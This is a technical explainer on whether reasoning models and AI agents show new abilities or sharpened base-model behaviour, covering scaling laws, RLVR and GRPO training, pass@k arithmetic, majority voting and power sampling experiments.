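# Are reasoning models and AI agents a new kind of progress, or repeated runs of earlier models?

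## What is the dispute about?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Until about 2023, developers improved models mainly by giving them more weights, more training text and more computing power. Since 2024, much of the gain has come from taking models that have already learned from text and training them further on problems with checkable answers, letting them write out pages of working before they answer, and connecting them to software so they can search the web, run code and try again.

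AI systems' scores in mathematics and programming have risen steeply, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the newer systems have abilities their predecessors lacked. Others think earlier models could already do most of what the newer systems can do, though rarely, and that the new methods in effect run those models many times and keep the good results. Researchers also disagree about the related question of whether past trends can be used to project the pace of improvement.

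### From GPT-3 to agents

Until 2023, the dominant stage of training was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. For example, it learns to assign most of the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given an exam question, it may answer it or add more questions in the same style.

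Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. They said they had scaled up earlier methods fairly directly, with a bigger model, more varied text and longer training. Yet GPT-3 could unscramble words or add three-digit numbers after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

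Three years later GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributed this kind of ability mainly to pretraining, because the base model did as well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions as the version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI also accurately forecast GPT-4's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting unseen text. It did so by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is training compute and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. Such a curve is called a scaling law, and successes like this one encouraged people to think of AI progress as predictable.

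In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the scale of pretraining grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4. In October 2025, he wrote that there had been little comparable growth since. GPT-4.5 increased the scale another tenfold, but OpenAI soon retired it.

By then, training methods had changed. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model taught by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write a long chain of thought before answering. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, the company's existing general model, solved 12%.

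DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its own training method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from a base model, sampled 16 answers to each question and had a program check them. Training then raised the probability of the text that had led to correct answers. The researchers rewarded correctness and a required layout, but did not constrain the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 steps, the model's single-attempt AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A reasoning model is one that has learned, mostly through RLVR, to reason at length before answering.

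Long answers take a lot of inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 7.4 million tokens (word fragments) on a standard set of benchmarks and scored 55. With reasoning on, it wrote 160 million and scored 71, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Models Beginning With OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 Transformed the Industry*.

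A language model only produces text, so the last ingredient is ordinary software that acts on it. If the model writes a command to run a test, this software, called a scaffold, runs the test and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A model working through many such steps towards a goal is an agent. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced two models, o3 and o4-mini, that had learned to use tools during reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can look up utility data, write a forecasting program, draw a graph and explain the result, changing its approach if a search returns something unexpected.

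### What "repeated runs" can mean

The claim that all this is just repeated runs of an earlier model could refer to any of these procedures:

- Resampling. Leave the weights alone and ask the same question many times. No attempt learns anything from another. OpenAI did this with o1: it drew 1,000 answers to each AIME problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function, and so raised the score from 74% to 93%.
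- Longer writing. Let the model go on at length within one attempt. Every sentence becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so it can split a problem up or catch a slip. This can also work on unchanged weights. Researchers found in 2022 that asking a model to "think step by step" improved its answers to simple logic and maths problems, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.
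- Looping. Put a model in a scaffold and call it again and again, with fresh information each time from searches, tests or error messages. In today's agents the model inside the loop is usually one that its developer has retrained, often for this very work.

The standard measure for resampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, its pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and its pass@256 is about 92%. But a high pass@k is of little use unless a person or program can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Unit tests can often do that for code, but there is no such test for a business plan.

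OpenAI's o1 does not get its results by running GPT-4o many times. OpenAI also gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer. This raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, according to the announcement's appendix, whose figures differ slightly from those in the main text. But a correct answer that appears once in 64 attempts cannot win such a vote, so the result leaves open whether GPT-4o sometimes found the correct answer but gave a wrong one more often.

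A weaker and more interesting version of the claim may still be true, which is that the earlier model could have produced the same solutions if someone had sampled enough and known which to keep. For agents, the phrase "repeated runs of earlier models" is trivially true in that an agent is one model called many times, but it is false if it implies that the model is an old one. None of the three procedures covers gains from a better base model, which may improve at the same time.

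### Sharpening and expansion

The weaker version, now called the sharpening claim, is that RLVR only makes a base model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. The opposing view, the expansion claim, is that RLVR lets a model solve problems its base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. Some papers, such as *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), call this "discovery" instead. The word "practical" is needed because a program that picked tokens at random would also produce a correct proof, given astronomically many attempts.

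Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions once both had enough attempts. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, is the main source of the sharpening claim, which still has firm supporters. Bangera and Gupta (2026) defend it in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* with measurements taken throughout training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, puts it most bluntly: "RL sharpens. It does not expand". Its evidence is a three-dollar experiment with one 14-billion-weight model.

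*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason why ordinary RLVR might stay within the base model's limits. RLVR reinforces the model's own successful attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce when every sampled attempt at a problem fails, as happens with problems beyond those limits. The paper argues that training on a curriculum of problems can overcome this.

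*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends expansion on different grounds. It argues that RLVR improves the model at simple sub-tasks it can already manage, and that the model then chains these into solutions that were absent before. Suppose, as an invented example, that a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem more than one time in three. Training has only made each step more reliable, which is sharpening, but the model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, which is expansion. Some of the disagreement may therefore depend on whether each side is measuring single steps or whole problems.

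Others think the answer depends on the case. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens behaviour where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. The Decoder reported that the researcher Nathan Lambert found the Yue paper's results unsurprising but objected that models trained only on two narrow sets of maths problems could not reveal the limits of reinforcement learning. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, described the question as still debated.

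### A difference in kind, and a rate

Even if the sharpening claim were settled, it would still be unclear whether recent progress differs in kind from that of the GPT-3 years, because people apply different tests. The strictest test is whether models can now solve any problems they couldn't solve before.

Another question is whether developers have found a new input that they can scale. OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model spends thinking. *o1 A Technical Primer* describes this as a second kind of scaling law, in which more inference compute produces better decisions, whereas the old laws linked training compute to better predictions. A sceptic can answer that anyone could already use more inference compute by resampling a model. The useful comparison is then between reasoning and non-reasoning models given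 equal inference compute. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025), a paper from Apple, made that comparison and reported an advantage for reasoning models only on puzzles of medium difficulty.

The loosest test is whether capability began to improve faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Faster improvement would show that something changed, but heavier spending could also cause it.

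These tests can easily give different results. If RLVR did nothing except turn one success in 256 attempts into success on nearly every attempt, the strictest test would show no change. But the model would have gone from useless to dependable for a user who can't check its answers, and for an agent that has to get fifty steps right in a row.

Whether anyone can project the rate of progress is a separate question, because a new kind of scaling might be as regular as the old one. OpenAI said that after it increased both training compute and thinking time a further tenfold for o3, it saw the same relation between compute and performance as in pretraining. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has likewise described reinforcement learning as the latest change in what developers scale.

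Ord quotes Amodei and disagrees with him. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model a thousand to a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. He therefore expects large gains in the areas developers train for and small gains elsewhere, and he would not be surprised if established trends stopped holding. He also grants that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that they may matter less than they first appear to.

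The opposite combination is also possible. If RLVR only draws out what a base model already contains, the gains are not a new kind of progress, and a trend line fitted to them will overestimate future progress once little is left to draw out. Yue and colleagues estimated that plenty was still left in 2025, since the training methods they tested fell well short of what the base models could reach with 256 attempts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested raising that limit by combining reasoning with a much bigger pretrained model.

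### The wider argument

An older dispute about what language models do at all underlies the technical one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". His working hypothesis is that their written reasoning prompts something like recall of the training text, whether or not the words make sense as an argument. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that the method works, but doubts that the written steps accurately show what the model is doing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model reasons as a human would, and thinks it is more productive to discuss what these systems can do. He dismisses the Apple findings as the result of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

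Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that reasoning models still fail to reason reliably about kinds of problems they weren't trained on. He was less certain after OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematical results in October 2026. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind the results might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, that wouldn't work outside mathematics. He wrote that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build a different kind of system, goes further and considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

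Much of the published evidence on these questions comes from small open models, because the leading companies keep the workings of their models secret. It also goes out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Of the nine findings about reasoning, five had largely disappeared in the newer models.

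## How far can repeated runs of an unchanged model go?

The most direct way to test the "repeated runs" idea is to run a model many times without changing its weights. Some researchers have given a model each problem up to 10,000 times and counted how many it solved at least once. Others have tried to get the benefit of many attempts in a single answer, using only the probabilities the model assigns to what it writes.

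### The arithmetic of pass@k

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It fails k times running with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is small, 1/p attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, as with 100 attempts at the 1% problem. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 tries therefore needs about 10,000 attempts for a 63% chance and about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

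Nobody knows p in advance. Researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k for some k no larger than n. Simply putting c/n in place of p gives a figure that is too low on average, so they use this estimator for each problem and average over the benchmark:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k).

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no correct sample. If 2 of 200 samples are correct, the estimator gives a pass@100 of 75%, while substituting 1% for p gives 63%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, only the estimator's errors cancel out.

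A benchmark average also doesn't show how much problems differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model. The model solved 10.3% of the problems with one attempt. If it had had a 10.3% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 82% of them within 16 attempts. It actually solved 31%, because it solved some problems often and others almost never. The share solved rose to 43% with 64 attempts and 62% with 256.

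### Up to 10,000 attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made this approach well known with *Large Language Monkeys*. They sampled two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, 10,000 times per problem on school and competition maths (GSM8K and MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F) and programming contests (CodeContests). They also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. The model got 250 attempts at each bug, each a whole session of reading and editing code. Smaller and older models were run on two of the benchmarks.

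| Model | Benchmark | Solved with fewer attempts | Solved with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% (100) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Pythia, eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% (1) | 0% (10,000) |

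On SWE-bench Lite, the best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% of issues. A weaker DeepSeek model solved more through repeated attempts alone. With just five attempts, it solved more issues than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, for less than a third of the price.

The gains were also fairly regular. For most models and tasks, the share of problems solved, c, followed the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted to the data. Within a model family, the curves had nearly the same shape but started from different places. For example, raising the share solved from 20% to 40% took roughly the same factor increase in attempts for a small model as for a large one. The fit was looser than for pretraining scaling laws, and poor for some models on the formal proofs.

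The last row of the table shows that even ten thousand attempts didn't improve the Pythia models' results on programming contests. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because the models had seen little code in pretraining. Repetition can raise a small chance of success, but it can't help much where the chance is practically zero.

The row above it needs some caution because marking only the final answer gives credit for lucky guesses, and 10,000 tries give many chances for one. The problem also affects AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B's correct answers to school maths problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those to problems it rarely solved. This is good evidence for Llama on easy problems, but little evidence for Pythia-160M,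 which has a fiftieth as many weights, on competition maths.

### Finding an answer and choosing it

A user who gets 10,000 answers still has to pick one. The figures above assume a judge who spots the correct answer whenever it appears.

The simplest substitute is majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 15% of the time. In 100 attempts, the right answer is almost certain to appear at least once, so pass@100 is close to 100%. But the wrong answer will usually win the vote, and more attempts make that more likely. Voting improves results only on problems where the right answer is already the model's most common one, and a hundred or so attempts are generally enough to identify the most common answer.

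A learned verifier could do better in principle, because it can recognise a good answer that appears only once. Brown and colleagues tried a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, both on its own and to weight votes. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best of the three selection methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. This shows a limit of one 2024 reward model, not of verifiers in general. In the same year, OpenAI's learned scorer achieved a large gain from 1,000 o1 answers, although that scorer was private and o1 was a much stronger model.

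Results don't level off in this way when attempts are checked automatically, since each new attempt either passes or fails. A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, so every extra success counts. Unit tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct. Tests can also miss errors, and the more attempts a system makes, the more likely it is that a wrong program will pass.

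Newer models still benefit from a vote among several answers. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested three recent models with 4 to 9 billion weights on maths, physics and programming. Combining eight answers by consensus beat a single answer by 2 to 13 percentage points in all nine cases.

On competition maths, though, repeated runs produce a correct answer much more often than a majority vote selects one. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10% of the AIME problems with one attempt and 30% with 16 attempts and a perfect judge. A majority vote over the same 16 answers got 16.7%. The version they trained with RLVR got 19.3% with one attempt. For a user with no way to check answers, one run of the trained model was therefore more accurate than a majority vote over 16 runs of the base model.

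On easier problems, however, repeated runs of an unchanged model can match an RLVR-trained version. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Power Sampling* that a vote over 16 answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 78.9% on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. An RLVR-trained version scored 78.5% with one attempt.

### Power sampling

Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, and verifiers need training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes a method that needs neither. It returns one answer and relies only on the probability the model assigns to the whole text.

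Let p(x) be the probability that a model writes the complete text x. Ordinary sampling draws from p. Power sampling aims to draw from

π(x) = p(x)^α / Z,

where α is greater than 1 and Z is the sum of p(x)^α over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Karan and Du used α = 4. If one text is twice as likely as another under p, it is 16 times as likely under π. This is the sharpening claim turned into a procedure: if the claim is right, the formula should give results similar to those of RLVR.

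Low-temperature sampling resembles power sampling and takes less compute, but it produces different results. It raises the probability of each next token to the power α without accounting for what comes later. Ji and colleagues give the example of a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. It starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%, so the model is right 71% of the time overall. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling makes the model guess 83% of the time, because guessing was already the more likely first step. Power sampling applies the exponent to the probability of the whole text instead. The most likely text is "plan, then answer 4", at 0.38, because guesses are split between two answers. These figures imply a success rate of 74% with low-temperature sampling and 86% with power sampling.

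No one can compute Z, because the number of possible texts is astronomically large. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a technique from the 1950s that needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so that Z cancels. Their procedure builds an answer in blocks:

1. Write the next 192 tokens with low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, discard everything after it and let the model write that part again.
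3. Replace the old text with the new one with probability min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}, where q is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other. Otherwise keep the old text.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The p terms in step 3 favour the more probable text, and the q terms correct for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others. With enough repetitions, the result is guaranteed to follow π, but the procedure doesn't test whether the answer is right.

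Karan and Du compared this with training on the MATH problem set using GRPO, the standard RLVR algorithm. The other two benchmarks were HumanEval, which has 164 short programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. All scores are percentages, based on one final answer per problem.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
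| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | RL training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | RL training | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
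| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | RL training | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of RL training on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval. This is strong evidence that ordinary single-attempt scores understate what a model can do without RL training. It also suggests that, on problems of this difficulty, the texts to which a model assigns the highest probability tend to be correct. When Karan and Du drew many power samples per problem, the success rate was above the base model's at first but matched it once the number of samples was large. This would be expected if power sampling finds, in fewer attempts, solutions that the base model would have reached anyway with more.

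The comparison favours power sampling in some ways. Sampling at a low temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. The reinforcement learning used only maths problems, so the programming and science scores measure how well maths training carries over. On Phi, this training lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's large lead there mostly reflects a bad training run. The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 671 tokens per MATH500 answer, against 600 before training. It hadn't learned to reason at great length as DeepSeek-R1 did, so the experiment doesn't test whether sampling can replace that kind of training.

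Power sampling also generates many more tokens than ordinary sampling. For an answer of T tokens, with blocks of B tokens and N rewrites per block, it generates about NT²/(4B) tokens. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many as ordinary sampling. The multiple grows with answer length, so a 6,000-token answer would take about 78 times as many tokens unless the blocks were larger. Ji and colleagues replaced the rewriting with short look-ahead samples at each step and cut the time per problem by up to a factor of ten, with equal or better scores.

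### What later tests found

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) reran Karan and Du's procedure on five small models, in a paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*. For the three models that both teams tested, their MATH500 scores were two to three points lower than Karan and Du's, but still higher than with low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, the advantage over low-temperature sampling disappeared for all three. Zhou and colleagues then improved the procedure by rewriting from points where the model's uncertainty jumps, which tend to be where it chooses an approach. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 73.1% to 79.0%.

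It is less clear that the gains come from the power distribution π itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined three power samplers and found that none gets close to π with a realistic amount of compute. The samplers mostly keep the most probable candidates and drop the rest. A much cruder method did almost as well. It writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this method, 70.6% with one of the power samplers and 63.1% with low temperature.

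Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match π closely. The Qwen model without chat training began giving answers too short to be useful. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so the most probable texts are often very short. The earlier samplers had avoided this problem only because they did not match π closely. With a chat-trained version of Qwen, close matching worked better than any sampler, but with Phi it did worse on MATH500 than the sampler it was meant to improve on.

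Zhou and colleagues did find that, at about the same token budget, their sampler beat picking the most probable of several finished answers in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two findings are compatible because Talwar and colleagues' crude method also selects among unfinished answers. Selecting before the answers are finished seems to matter more than following the exact formula.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out when sharpening should help at all. For a single problem, let P be the chance that a power sample is correct. They proved that

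dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, both measured under the current sharpened distribution. More sharpening helps when correct answers are likelier than wrong ones and hurts when they are less likely. The best α therefore varies between problems. Among 20 MATH500 problems, one was already at 100% with α = 2, while another did best at α = 16, the highest value they tried.

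Sharpening can also make a vote pick the wrong answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by three different routes, each with probability 15%, and a wrong answer by one route with probability 25%. The right answer leads by 45% to 25%. Raising each route's probability to the fourth power makes the wrong route outweigh the three right ones combined by more than two to one. Yang and colleagues found that weighting answers in this way lowered the consensus score in seven of their nine cases. In the worst case, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%.

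Harder problems are the most serious limit. Zhang and colleagues applied Karan and Du's power sampling to three newer base models and trained each of them with RLVR for comparison. On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training. For example, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while training raised it to 84.4%. The result differs from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues used a tougher baseline, ordinary sampling at a fairly low temperature. Power sampling also didn't extend the range of problems the model could solve. Over eight runs, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

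On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, power sampling did not consistently beat ordinary sampling for either Qwen model, and RL training stayed 6 to 14 points ahead. For the smaller model, power sampling also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition. Zhou and colleagues saw small gains on the 2026 AIME, but even their improved sampler scored only 3% to 13%. A likely explanation, based on Xiao and colleagues' formula, is that the most probable text on a hard problem is often a plausible mistake, which sharpening makes more common.

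The effect of model size is largely unknown. Ji and colleagues tested one larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights. Their faster sampler raised its MATH500 score from 57.7% to 74.8%, while sampling at low temperature alone reached 68.2%. They had no RL-trained version of the model for comparison. Qwen2.5-32B is the largest model in any of these power-sampling experiments, but it is less than a fifth the size of GPT-3.

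## How does reinforcement learning change a model?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, unlike power sampling, which on hard problems recovers little of the gain from training. A single step of reinforcement learning is simple enough to work through by hand.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the standard RLVR algorithm. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network about as large as the model itself to estimate how well an answer is likely to do (Yang, Fu and colleagues, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same question.

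### One training step

1. Sample a group of G answers to one question from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.
2. Check each answer and give it a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Adjust the weights so that every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

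The program then throws the answers away and samples new ones from the updated model. Leaving out two safeguards, the change to the weights θ in step 4 is proportional to

Σᵢ Aᵢ × (average over the tokens of answer i of ∇ log π(token)),

where π(token) is the probability the model gave that token and ∇ log π(token) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. One safeguard caps how much a token's probability can usefully change within one batch. The other is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

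Suppose one of eight answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong answer's is (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38. The eight advantages add up to zero.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
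| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success is reinforced most strongly, but a group of answers gives the most training signal when half of them are right. All tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so if a correct answer includes a false start that the model later abandons, training reinforces the false start too. Over many groups this should mostly average out, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

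### Groups in which every answer fails

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the question, and only the KL penalty still acts on the weights.

This is a serious obstacle on hard problems. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success 7.7% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success. Larger groups help. At the 1% success rate, a group of 64 attempts contains a success 47% of the time.

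*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) measured the downside of this. The researchers sorted the MATH benchmark's training problems by how well two base models did on them in eight attempts, then trained each model on different subsets. The scores below are averages over five maths benchmarks.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
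|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.9 | 36.1 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 |
| Solved at least once in eight attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Failed all eight times | 31.9 | 35.5 |

All of the benefit came from problems that the model already solved sometimes. Adding problems it had failed eight times made the result slightly worse.

### The argument that training can only sharpen

The update formula contains only answers that the model wrote, so a correct solution that never appears in a sample is left out of it. This is the main theoretical reason to expect sharpening, and *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states it precisely.

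They take a single question and look for the distribution over answers that reaches a chosen success rate while staying as close as possible to the base model, again measured by KL divergence. Let q(y) be the probability that the base model writes answer y, and let c be the total probability of all correct answers. The solution is

π(y) = q(y) × e^(βR(y)) / (1 − c + c × e^β),

where R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets how strongly training favours correct answers.

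Reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of every correct answer by one factor and the probability of every wrong answer by another. If the base model is right 1% of the time and training raises that to 90%, each correct answer becomes 90 times as likely and each wrong one about a tenth as likely. A correct proof that the base model wrote once in a million attempts now appears 90 times in a million. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero.

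Wu and colleagues also checked what happens to solutions that a model doesn't find. They took worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and measured their perplexity under a model with 1.5 billion weights, before and after a long run of reinforcement learning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so a higher value means the solution is less probable. On AIME 2024 problems that neither version solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 8.8 to 14.9. On olympiad problems that only the trained version solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Part of the rise may come from style, since a model trained into one style of writing will give lower probability to text in other styles.

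### What the argument leaves out

The rule that zero stays at zero hardly ever applies. A language model gives every possible next token, and so every finite text, a probability above zero. The sharpening claim is therefore trivially true unless it is limited to a practical number of attempts, which is what Wu and colleagues measure. Even a large sample leaves a lot open: 8,192 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below 0.037%. The true rate could be one in 5,000 or one in a trillion. (Many experiments, including theirs, also use a sampling rule that discards the least likely tokens. Under that rule some texts really are impossible until training raises the probability of their tokens.)

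The formula also sets no limit on how much more likely training can make a rare solution. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, training it to a 90% success rate multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 900,000. Most people would call that a new ability. The obstacle is the zero-reward problem, because the model has to produce a correct answer by chance before training can reinforce it.

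Reinforcement learning also depends on which answers the current model can find by chance, and these change as the model is trained. *DeepSeekMath* includes a test of this with a simpler method, which trains a model only on correct answers. One version used answers from the original model throughout, and the other used answers from the model as it improved. The two did about equally well at first, but the second later did clearly better.

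The largest gap in the theory is that it treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* shows how much training on one problem can improve performance on others. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem in each of 30 runs. Training on one problem of medium difficulty raised the model's score on the MATH500 benchmark from 64% to 72%, slightly more than training on the full set did.

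Sharing weights can also hurt performance. One of the hard problems asked for an angle in a diagram, and the model sometimes got it right by writing "40" with no working. The checker graded only the final answer, so training reinforced answering without working. Over 58 steps, the average length of the model's answers fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH500 score fell from 65% to 48%.

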